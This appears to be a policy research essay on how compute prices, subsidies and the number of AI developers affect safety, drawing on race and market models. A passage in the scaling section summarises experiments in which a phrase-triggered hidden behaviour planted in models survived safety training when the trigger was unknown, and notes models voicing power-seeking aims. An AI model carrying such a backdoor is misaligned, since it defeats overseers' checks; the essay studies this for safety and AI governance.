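If *θ* is above the threshold, a government could improve safety by making compute more expensive. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss two policies that would probably raise its price, though mainly as ways to slow AI progress. One is a quota on how many AI chips manufacturers may produce each year. The other is a "compute reserve", in which governments buy most of the advanced chips and release them gradually. Sastry and colleagues warn that a quota would most harm people who already struggle to afford compute. If the trade-off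 is strong enough to put *θ* above the threshold, the compute price that best protects the public may therefore also keep newcomers out.

### Which developer to subsidise

Jensen and colleagues also tested what happens when a government discounts computing power for one developer but not its rival. The results depend on who can cause a disaster. In one version of the model, every developer can cause one, which suits accidents during development. In the other, only the winner can, which suits a danger that arises only from the most advanced system.

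| Who gets the subsidy | If any developer can cause a disaster | If only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, with compute almost free | Disaster becomes very unlikely | Disaster becomes very unlikely |
| The stronger developer instead of the weaker | Safer if *θ* is high, less safe if it is low | Safer if *θ* is above −1 |
| The developer that thinks safety is harder to achieve | No reliable rule | Safer if the two disagree enough |
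| The developer that would lose more in a disaster | Less safe if *θ* is low, otherwise depends on the other values | Much the same, with some exceptions near *θ* = 0 |

A very large subsidy can improve safety by putting the favoured developer so far ahead that its rivals can barely compete, which lets it put its cheap compute into safety. A smaller subsidy may reduce safety. When Jensen and colleagues gradually lowered one developer's price, safety at first declined unless *θ* was fairly low, and improved only when the discount became very large. The safety gain from a very large subsidy also requires *d* to be above zero, because a rival with no hope of winning would otherwise have no reason to be careful. The gain can fail to appear if the leader benefits from faster progress even without competition. Such a subsidy works against the goal of widening access, because it makes AI safer by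 shutting other developers out.

With a moderate subsidy, whether it is safer to help a strong developer or a weak one depends on how the recipient's rival reacts. In the main example, one developer was twice as productive as the other, and whichever received the subsidy paid half price. When the trade-off was strong (high *θ*), helping the weaker developer narrowed the gap and encouraged both to cut corners, while helping the stronger one gave it enough of a lead to spend more on safety. At the highest values of *θ*, the best policy was to subsidise neither. When the trade-off was weak (low *θ*), both were willing to invest in safety, and widening the gap mainly pushed the weaker developer to take risks. A programme for newcomers will usually help the weaker developer, so in this model it is safest when *θ* is low.

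Whether subsidising a careful developer improves safety depends on why the developer is careful. Jensen and colleagues first treated carefulness as a belief about *A*, the productivity of safety work. A careful developer believes that *A* is low, so safety takes a lot of effort. Its rival may believe that safety is easy and underinvest in it however much compute it has. Subsidising the careful developer is better if the rival is badly mistaken and only the winner can cause a disaster, but subsidising the rival can be safer if it is only slightly too optimistic.

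They also modelled a more careful developer as one with more to lose from a disaster, meaning a higher *d*. In many cases, subsidising the less careful developer then produced a safer outcome. That developer responds more strongly to competition, so giving it a lead relieves pressure that would otherwise make it cut corners, and the careful developer won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up. Subsidising the careful developer can lead its rival to take risks that the careful developer can't offset. In one example where one developer's *d* was twice the other's, subsidising the developer with the lower *d* was safer at every value of *θ* tested. When the researchers made safety work ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, the careful developer became the better one to subsidise at high values of *θ*.

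These results complicate the argument for backing a new company because its founders care about safety. The founders' intentions matter, but so does how an established rival would respond. The model doesn't cover developers that care only about safety and not about winning.

### How far to trust the model

Jensen and colleagues tested their main results numerically rather than proving them mathematically. They wrote a program that repeatedly calculated each developer's best response to the others until the choices stopped changing. They tried many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held for all of them. They describe the claims as robust observations about the model, but an untested combination could still contradict one. The equations allow any number of developers, but they analyse pricing mostly with two.

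The model's most serious limitation for a debate about barriers to entry is that no developer can enter or leave the race. In reality, cheaper compute might bring in a new developer or keep a failing one going. The model shows how existing developers respond to a lower price but leaves out any effect of having more competitors, so a weak developer in the model is only a partial stand-in for an entrant.

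The model also leaves out data and staff, although staff make up a large part of development costs. A company short of safety researchers can't fix the shortage by buying chips. Developers in the model also choose all their spending at once, so they never find out during the race that they have fallen behind.

An experiment with human players gives some support to the idea that developers who fall behind take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind were especially likely to take risks. Participants in general often chose unsafe development because it was faster and paid better. They did so even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90 per cent, though typically less often than when the risk was lower. The experiment can't show whether a company with lawyers, investors and a reputation would behave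 the same way.

### Does safety keep up as models grow?

Jensen and colleagues had little evidence about the real value of *θ*. They cited an experiment in which models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they got larger, a result that would be the favourable case. Later researchers have measured how much compute it takes to defend models against attacks.

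In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models of many sizes by adding text designed to make them fail. Most tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email was spam. Without special safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. The researchers then used adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks against it. Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute.

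Pretraining also takes more compute as models grow, so an increase in the compute needed for adversarial training doesn't by itself show that safety is falling behind. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the data to compare the two. Canale calculated how much adversarial training each model needed to bring the attack success rate down to 10 per cent. The compute required grew as model size to the power of 0.60 (95 per cent interval 0.42 to 0.78). These models all learned from the same amount of text, so their pretraining compute grew in proportion to their size. A model with ten times the pretraining compute therefore needed about four times the compute for adversarial training.

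We can translate this into Jensen and colleagues' model, although Canale doesn't make the connection. To keep *s* constant in that model, safety compute must grow in proportion to performance compute raised to the power of *θβ*/*α*. If pretraining counts as performance compute and adversarial training as safety compute, *θβ*/*α* is about 0.6. Since that is below 1, *θ* is below *α*/*β*, so cheaper compute should improve this kind of safety.

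The result may not apply to the systems people worry about most. The largest model in this analysis had 2.6 billion parameters, and its task was to spot spam. Smaller models also went through more rounds of training, which may have overstated how much computing power they needed and made the exponent look too low. With a weaker form of adversarial training, no model met the target.

Canale also held the attacker's effort fixed, but cheaper compute would help attackers too. When Howe and colleagues doubled the compute for both attackers and defenders, attacks succeeded more often at every model size they studied. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage. Jensen and colleagues' model has no attackers, so it leaves out this drawback of making compute cheaper for everyone.

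Canale then tried correcting several kinds of bad behaviour in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, most of them at sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size (an exponent of −0.05). For answers that expressed risky aims, such as seeking power, the exponent was 0.48. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, it was 0.89, but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether safety was keeping up. Canale also planted a hidden behaviour triggered by a phrase. Training removed it quickly when the trainer knew the phrase, but when the trainer didn't, the behaviour survived at four of the five sizes tested.

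The value of *θ* may therefore differ between dangers. Canale shows that if costs keep growing in this way, the danger with the highest exponent eventually takes up most of the safety budget, even if the average looks manageable. Results from small models can also be too optimistic, and the exponents for false answers and risky aims did rise towards 1 among the larger models. Canale's paper is a preprint and makes no claim about frontier models.

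Compute may matter less than how a developer uses it. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of safety, security and privacy, reports that results improved with model size up to about 4 billion parameters, after which the methods used after pretraining mattered more. One form of distillation made a 14-billion-parameter model more robust to adversarial text, while another removed nearly all its robustness. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), giving a model more compute while it answers doesn't necessarily protect it from attack, but it can help a lot if training has prepared the model to use it. A new developer might therefore gain more from a published safety method than from cheaper computing power.

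Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about what safety compute can achieve. In this later model, half of what developers learn about safety comes with time and needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the compute devoted to it. Raising every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute speeds up learning by only about 60 per cent and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on the pace of research reduces it to 4.1 per cent, because developers have more time to learn before their systems become most dangerous. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so these figures are not estimates of the actual risk. But if safety depends more on time than on compute, a subsidy that speeds up development could do harm even if developers spend part of it on safety.

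### Discounts in return for safety

In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the 2023 paper, Jensen concluded that changing prices alone was not "an especially promising way to improve safety". A discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

The earlier example shows why. Suppose *θ* is 2 and a developer divides its compute equally between performance and safety. If the price of compute halves and the developer doubles both, its chance of avoiding disaster falls from 80 to 74 per cent. If it gets the discount only on condition that the chance stays at 80 per cent, it can still increase its performance compute by 56 per cent on the same budget, as long as it increases its safety compute by 144 per cent. It has a good reason to accept the condition because it ends up with a more capable system that is no more dangerous.

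In a follow-up, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen distinguishes this discount from choosing a developer with a good safety record. The discount depends on how safe the developer is after receiving it, so a careful company can't take the discount and then relax its standards. A less careful rival can also qualify by meeting the target, so it has less reason to react by taking more risks.

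Modelling of voluntary commitments also supports the idea. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) found that punishing every developer who takes risks can be bad for society. Letting developers choose whether to promise to act safely, and penalising those who break the promise, worked well in all the short races they modelled. A compute discount would give developers a reason to make the promise, and losing the discount could serve as the penalty.

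Existing proposals are less demanding. In its *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), the US advocacy group ARI proposes a 25 per cent tax credit for safety and security research by companies that publish and maintain a responsible scaling policy, a document explaining how they will manage risks as their models improve. Unlike a general compute discount, this would lower the cost of safety work without lowering the cost of performance. But publishing a policy is much easier than passing an audit, and companies would have an incentive to label ordinary research as safety research. The proposal is also aimed at frontier developers, so it would do little for smaller newcomers.

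AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues that tax credits and government purchasing can encourage safety without the compliance costs that make companies oppose regulation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that subsidies raise safety investment and profits but require public money. It also finds that audits and fines raise safety investment without public money but reduce profits.

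Someone also has to check that developers do what they agreed to. GovAI's *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that cloud companies keep records and help regulators enforce the rules. These companies already know how many chip-hours each customer uses, but they can't easily see what the chips are doing, and Sastry and colleagues warn that careless monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets. A cloud company might therefore not be able to tell how much of a developer's compute went to safety. Testing the finished system avoids that problem, provided the tests can detect the dangers that matter. Independent testers would be better, since many cloud companies also invest in AI developers or compete with them.

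Conditions like these would probably influence small developers more than the leaders. A 10 per cent discount on Anthropic's compute and infrastructure would have cost about $1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly the EU's maximum offer for the first phase of its gigafactories. A startup or university that depends on subsidised compute has a much stronger reason to accept safety conditions. Few public programmes impose such conditions, although Sastry and colleagues warn that poorly supervised grants in other sciences have paid for unjustifiably risky research. A programme could keep small awards simple and require a safety audit only for grants large enough to train a powerful model.

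## Does adding developers make the race riskier?

In most economic models, adding a developer makes the race riskier if the newcomer is nearly as capable as the leading developers. Jensen and colleagues' model of compute prices left this question open, but other researchers have varied the number of developers directly. Their results can change or even reverse if the newcomer is unusually cautious, developers publish everything they discover, or nobody cares much who wins.

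### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is also the chance of avoiding a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the teams' enmity. If *e* is 0.4, losing to a rival is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

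*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the solution for teams that know one another's capabilities. If the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ* to overtake it. The runner-up prefers to lose if its expected payoff from losing, (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity, is greater than *s* − *Δ*. This is true whenever *s* is less than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can choose safety of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without losing. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

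Extra teams raise the risk because they tend to shrink the leader's margin. The more capabilities one draws at random, the closer together the top two are likely to be. With *n* teams, and *μ* at least as large as *e*, the average risk is:

1 − [*μ* / (*e*(*n* + 1))] × [1 − (1 − *e*/*μ*)<sup>*n* + 1</sup>]

The last column of the table uses this formula with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5. The other two columns come from solving the same model for teams that know less.

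| Teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Hostility makes the race more dangerous. When *e* rises from 0.5 to 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster, the risk with two fully informed teams rises from 42 to 67 per cent. The risk falls when skill matters more than risk-taking, which a higher *μ* represents. With *μ* at 4 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 12 per cent for two teams and 27 per cent for five.

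*Racing to the Precipice* also reports that danger increases as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. In this example, complete ignorance is safest because a team can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. But teams that know only their own capability take more risk than fully informed ones.

In the model, an extra team can also reduce the risk, though only slightly. A team that knows only its own capability chooses safety of *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), so each new rival makes it less careful. But a new rival also makes the winner more likely to be very capable, and more capable teams choose more safety. With *μ* at 1 and *e* at 0.1, the risk is 39.4 per cent for two teams, 37.5 for three and 40.5 for five. A third team reduces the risk only if *e* is below one-seventh. An *e* that low would mean companies were almost as happy to see a rival succeed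 as to succeed themselves, which is hard to believe when they compete for the same customers and investors.

### Why companies don't simply agree to be careful

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), treat the problem as one of collective action. They believe many AI companies would prefer a safer industry, but each bears the full cost of its own caution. Testing takes money and time, some profitable products may never reach the market, and a slower company may miss the advantages of being first, such as early access to scarce chips, data and staff. Buyers put little pressure on a company if they can't judge a product's safety or if the harm falls on somebody else.

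Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier:

- developers trust one another;
- they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
- a developer loses little if it is careful and others aren't;
- a developer gains little by cheating while others are careful;
- they all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

They suggest that companies correct false beliefs about how far ahead or how reckless their rivals are, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward those that meet safety standards. More developers would probably make trust harder to build, since a careful company would have to rely on more rivals and find out what each was doing. But an entrant could also join shared research and increase everyone's gains from it.

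Being first may not matter much, because a later company can learn from the leader's research, wait for clearer regulation and see what customers want. If those advantages are larger than the leader's, a developer has less reason to rush, however many competitors it has.

Bova and colleagues studied a "windfall clause", which makes losing less bad by having developers promise to give a share of any enormous profits to good causes. If they pledge half, and consider a rival's donations only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster, the clause reduces the effective enmity in the example with *e* at 0.5 to about 0.28. The risk for three fully informed teams then falls from 53 to 34 per cent, below the 42 per cent for two teams without the clause. So changing what the loser gets can outweigh the effect of adding a competitor. In this version, every team has to sign before the clause takes effect, and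 a winner powerful enough to ignore the courts might not pay.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

A new competitor does not necessarily add resources to the industry. It may hire staff and rent chips that existing companies would otherwise have used. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed, and AGI is then more likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrives.

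A simple contest shows why smaller firms might favour speed. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed, and it increases its own speed by an amount equal to 1 per cent of that total. If it is one of two equal firms, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5 percentage points. If it is one of ten, its chance rises by about 0.9 points, because its rivals start with a larger combined share for it to take. The smaller firm also has less reason to spend on safety if only the winner's system is dangerous, because it will probably not win.

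Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of AGI to each firm turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

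*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that, in what it calls the "suicide region", competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible despite expected losses. It argues that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe deployment. Both models assume that a firm can't stop the race by leaving it, so even a company that fears the technology may keep building it.

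Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe if the number of firms is below the critical number, and more likely if it is above. Dziuda attributes the lower risk to a few well-supplied firms having room to work on both safety and capability. When the number of firms is above the critical number, they are already in a race that they expect to leave them worse off, so more resources may only intensify it.

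The same government spending on compute could therefore have opposite effects on risk, depending on whether it supports a few existing developers or creates many new ones. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. It is hard to say whether today's industry is above or below the critical number, because that depends on the value of winning and the chance of catastrophe, and nobody has measured either reliably.

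### How much delay will a developer accept?

Gan frames the argument as a single decision about whether to take one more month. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer keeps a fixed 5 per cent of its compute for safety, chooses what share to spend on making its AI more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. If a developer slows down, safety researchers have longer to learn before its systems reach each level of capability, but those systems also remain in use for longer along the way.

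The benefit of a month's delay is the amount by which it reduces the total hazard, and a developer accepts the delay only if that reduction is at least:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*Π*/(*Π* + *NB*)

*N* is the number of developers, and *r* is their monthly discount rate, which measures how much they prefer money now to money later. *Π* is the prize for commercial leadership, and *B* is what each developer is worth without it. *κ* measures how much a head start helps. Gan sets *r* at 0.25 per cent, *κ* at 7.5 per cent and *Π* at three times *B*. With these values, a developer with a year's head start over an equal rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning the prize.

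With three developers, each would wait a month only for a reduction in total hazard of at least 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 3/6, or about 8.3 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe started at 75 per cent, that reduction in hazard would lower it by about 2 percentage points.

In the formula, a developer gains from a month of extra speed through earlier profits and better odds of winning. It weighs that gain against only the hazard from its own work, which is 1/*N* of the industry's total. A month's delay is therefore worthwhile to the developer only if it reduces the industry's total hazard by at least *N* times that gain.

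| Equal developers | Own gain from a month of speed | Reduction in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 2.75% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 2.66% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Adding developers speeds up the race mainly because each one takes a smaller fraction of the danger into account. Each developer's own gain hardly changes, and it falls slightly between three developers and four. With four developers, each already puts as much compute into capability as the model allows, so a fifth doesn't make the race faster.

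If one rule set the same pace for everyone, the developers would accept a month's delay for a hazard reduction of just 0.25 per cent, because no developer could get ahead by rushing and the rule would reflect the whole hazard. The pace that maximises their joint profits stretches the takeoff period to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent. It also nearly stops capability research, which falls to 0.06 per cent of compute. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe is still 47 per cent.

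### What happens if everyone publishes everything?

Gan also considers developers who publish all their capability findings immediately. They then share a single frontier, so nobody can get ahead and speed no longer improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. Each developer's work also adds to the combined danger from everyone's systems. A developer's share of the benefit from faster progress equals its share of the added danger, so it makes the same choice as the industry would under a common rule.

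If developers shared everything, the reduction in hazard a developer needs to accept a month's delay would fall to *r*, however many developers there were, and adding another would not make the race faster. This is the best theoretical argument for combining wider entry with open research, but developers would have to share much more than their models' weights. Someone who downloads the weights still doesn't know which experiments failed or what the developer plans to try next.

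In practice, developers usually publish late and leave things out. A developer that published four months after each discovery would keep a four-month lead over its rivals. That lead would raise its chance of winning a three-way contest from 33 to about 40 per cent, according to Gan's formula. Research it kept private would give it a further advantage. The model also doesn't account for foreign developers, who could use the published findings without sharing their own.

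Gan's model treats catastrophe as a loss of control or a similar failure of the AI itself. It leaves out criminals and hostile governments who might use published findings to cause harm. Publication might therefore slow the race but still increase the total danger, particularly if the findings help people misuse AI. Publishing only safety methods would avoid much of that problem, but developers with better capability research would keep their advantage.

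### How much depends on the assumptions

The 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that three racing developers put half their compute into capability research, then chooses the value of *κ* that makes them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest for the prize would have to be for developers to race this hard, and how the race would change with more or fewer of them, but not whether they are racing this hard.

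Competition does less harm in a less dangerous scenario. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. When the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes three developers settle on half their compute. The argument for delay also depends on safety research progressing in the meantime. If researchers learned nothing, slowing down would only leave dangerous systems in use for longer, so competing developers would not choose it and a common rule would not require it.

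The strength of the contest may matter at least as much as the number of developers. Halving *κ* while keeping three developers cuts the chance of catastrophe to 49 per cent, slightly below the 53 per cent for two developers with the original *κ*. Governments might lower *κ* by making it easier for customers to switch suppliers, so that being first secures less of the market. This could reduce the pressure to rush without keeping any developers out.

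Gan fixes the share of compute that goes to safety, so developers can't cut it in response to a new rival. They also can't compete by offering a safer product. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms trade safety for speed, so their model is the better guide to that choice. Their result also counts against more competition, which makes Gan's somewhat more convincing. But both models assume that arriving first brings a large reward.

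Gan's main calculation also assumes that adding a developer makes each one's work less dangerous. At a given pace, four developers create the same total hazard as three, so each causes a quarter of it instead of a third. This isolates the effect of competition, but a fourth developer with an equally powerful system would more plausibly add to the danger. In another version, Gan therefore gives every developer the same hazard as each has in the three-developer case. For a developer to accept a month's delay, the hazard must then fall by about 7.5 per cent with two developers, 8.3 with three and 8.0 with four.

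In that version, a fourth developer makes the others slightly more willing to wait. But in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five, each additional developer raised the total risk because there were more systems that could go wrong.

Each new developer in Gan's model also starts with as much compute and equally good technology as each existing one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of resources among all the firms when they add more. Most real entrants probably fall between these two cases. A public grant may bring new chips into the industry, but the researchers who use them often come from another developer.

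### Will rivals slow down for a careful newcomer?

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a cautious public developer can make the race safer. According to UChicago Harris, a government project designed for safety would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to be more careful. A private firm that could convincingly commit to moving slowly would also make the race safer, because its rivals would feel less pressure to keep up and could slow down too. That might leave all of them better off.

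Gan's results give less reason to expect rivals to follow a cautious developer. When one of three developers almost stops capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three. This calculation concerns a developer already in the race, whereas a cautious public entrant would join it, leaving the private developers still competing with one another.

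If one developer slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if *Π*/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With two developers, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize *Π* must exceed three times *B* for them to do so, and with four, eight times. A careful developer therefore has less influence in a crowded field, unless the prize is very large.

A public project would also have to be good enough to influence the leading developers. Apertus, the Swiss public model, was too weak to threaten them, so slowing its development would have given them little reason to slow their own.

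Two equally capable firms may be able to restrain each other without government involvement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each vary their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. In the model, there is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. After that, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any time, and it becomes more likely as the gap grows.

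Both firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, they keep pace with safety knowledge, because each would lose too much from a disaster. At risk levels in between, either pattern can last, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. They may keep racing even though both would earn more by slowing down.

Two tied firms at the safety limit would prefer to go slowly together if the effective disaster risk from racing is at least as high as the profit growth they would give up. Suppose their profits would grow by 4 per cent a year if both raced, and safety knowledge advances at half their maximum speed. Slowing down would halve that growth, so they would be better off doing it if racing carried an effective disaster risk of at least 2 per cent a year. Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth, while a stronger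 preference for immediate profits makes it harder.

Fudenberg and Koh also show that secrecy undermines restraint. If a firm can hide its latest capabilities for a time, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. They don't vary the number of firms, but more firms would presumably mean more secrets to uncover. If so, a government that helps newcomers reach the frontier may also need to require them to disclose what their unreleased models can do.

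Competition can make firms delay releasing AI systems. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied two firms that can each release a system immediately or test it privately first. If both systems are likely to have the same faults and private tests are poor, each firm may prefer to let the other release first and learn from the results. The firms then release fewer systems early than they would if they coordinated to maximise their joint profits.

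This doesn't show that extra developers reduce risk, because Choi and colleagues compare two competing firms with the same two firms acting together. Under other conditions, competition makes the firms release too soon. Early release becomes more likely as the advantage of being first grows and as the two systems become more alike. Newcomers who all adapt the same base model might therefore increase the pressure to release early without adding much variety. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can withdraw a system once a fault appears, which is impossible with open weights.

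### Does a developer far behind count as a competitor?

Most newcomers don't resemble the extra developers in these models. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' race where everyone knows every team's capability, only the gap between the top two matters. If the leader's capability is 0.8, the runner-up's is 0.6 and *e* is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Adding a team at 0.3 doesn't change that, but adding one at 0.75 cuts the lead to 0.05 and raises the chance of disaster to 90 per cent. The average chance of disaster is higher with three or five teams than with two because the model gives every team the same chance of being near the top.

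Under Gan's formula, a developer four months behind three tied leaders would have about a 20 per cent chance of winning, and one two years behind would have about a 5 per cent chance. With the two-year laggard competing, each leader would still gain about 2.75 per cent from being a month faster. The laggard would barely affect the leaders' speed unless it caused much of the industry's hazard, but its own system could still cause an accident or help a criminal.

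In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leading firm's capability creates danger, so a trailing firm adds none until it takes the lead. The leader may pause when it gets too far ahead of safety knowledge, but only until that knowledge or its rival catches up, so it can pause longer when its rival is further behind.

The public programmes described earlier therefore add few competitors in this sense. Anthropic and xAI were different, because they raised enough money to compete directly with the leaders. The models, and the risks they predict, would apply much more closely to a policy that helped create another company like these two.

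Followers can still put pressure on the leaders if they catch up quickly. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may have no finish line, so companies would have to keep working to stay ahead. They cite earlier research on such races, which suggests that a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed when its nearest rival is further behind. Cheap copying could keep followers close behind the leader even if they never overtake it. Help for followers is therefore most likely to speed up the race when it brings them within a few months of the best models.

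## Do customers reward safer developers?

Competition can make products safer when customers can tell which one is safer and would themselves be harmed by an unsafe one. When the harm falls on other people, competition can favour weaker safeguards.

Suppose a travel company is choosing between two AI chatbots. The safer one costs $10,000 more a year and reduces expected losses from bad advice by $15,000. If the company would bear all those losses, it gains $5,000 by buying the safer chatbot. But if it would bear only $3,000 and other people would bear the other $12,000, it gains $7,000 by buying the cheaper one. A developer without rivals could decide to sell only the safer chatbot, and the company might still buy it. Once a rival offers the cheaper version, the careful developer has to match it or lose the sale.

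Some safeguards also work against the customer directly. A person who wants malicious software will look for a developer whose model doesn't refuse to write it.

### When accidents cost the buyer money

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy of the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, models the favourable case. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers, but the provider loses nothing directly.

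The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee for the model, adds safety training of its own, and competes for customers. A firm's cost per sale is:

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *n* is the provider's safety data and *k* is the firm's own. *ρ* (between 0 and 1) measures how well the provider's general data carries over to the firm's particular task, and *β* measures how quickly accidents decline as data increases. *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* sets the extra cost of accidents from insufficient training.

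A firm that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The sales it takes from rivals benefit the firm but not the industry as a whole, because other firms lose them. Each firm therefore does more safety training than it would if the firms were maximising their joint profit.

The table shows the results for an example where *β* is 1 and the firms' products are moderately alike (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). Market size stays the same, and the firms still do some of their own safety training. The amounts are relative to what each firm would use if two were competing.

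| Competing firms | Safety data behind each firm's model | Amount that would maximise industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

When ten firms compete, each uses twice as much safety data as would maximise the industry's profit, so their products are safer than if they colluded. But each uses a third less than it would if there were only two firms, because it sells less and so saves less by making each sale safer. The accident rate due to insufficient training is then 50% higher than with two firms, so adding firms can make each product less safe.

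Product similarity also has a mixed effect. With two firms, safety declines as similarity rises to about 0.67 on the same scale, then improves. Competition at first reduces the profit each firm could gain from safety, but when products are nearly interchangeable, a small cost advantage wins many customers.

The provider's incentives are different because its safety training improves every firm's model. The more firms use its model, the more it gains from that training. Tsoy finds that when there are enough of these firms, the provider does all the safety training, and it does more with each additional firm. New firms that build on an existing model can therefore make products safer if many such firms already exist and leave safety to the provider.

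The provider may still spend too little, because it pays for the training before it negotiates the fees, and the firms then keep part of the value it has created. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, the provider charges a flat fee, and *ρ* is 0.5. As long as the firms also do their own training, the provider collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit. The firms make up the difference, so their products are just as safe, but at a higher cost to them. They would all gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates its own fee.

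The provider also does more safety training when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges per token. A per-token fee raises the firms' cost per sale, so they use the model less.

In an extension of the model with several providers, a firm can lower the fee it pays by threatening to switch, but this doesn't change how much safety training anyone does. This assumes that switching is costly, since otherwise the providers would compete away their profits and leave the market. An open-weight model also helps firms bargain for lower fees, but a firm that adopts one loses the provider's additional safety training, so its product will generally be less safe. By this account, newcomers that offer rival models make AI cheaper for business customers without making it safer.

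Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic harm. It covers errors such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which are common enough that developers can reduce them at a predictable rate by adding data. It also assumes that somebody notices the accident and makes the firm pay. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so it has no more financial reason to prevent an accident that would kill thousands of people than one that would only bankrupt it. The result therefore provides little evidence about the dangers that most worry critics of wider entry.

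### When lighter scrutiny helps a newcomer

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies a market where customers choose the model that performs best. Any pressure to be safe comes from the public and regulators, who watch an established company more closely than a newcomer. The paper examines how much training data the newcomer would need to outperform the established company.

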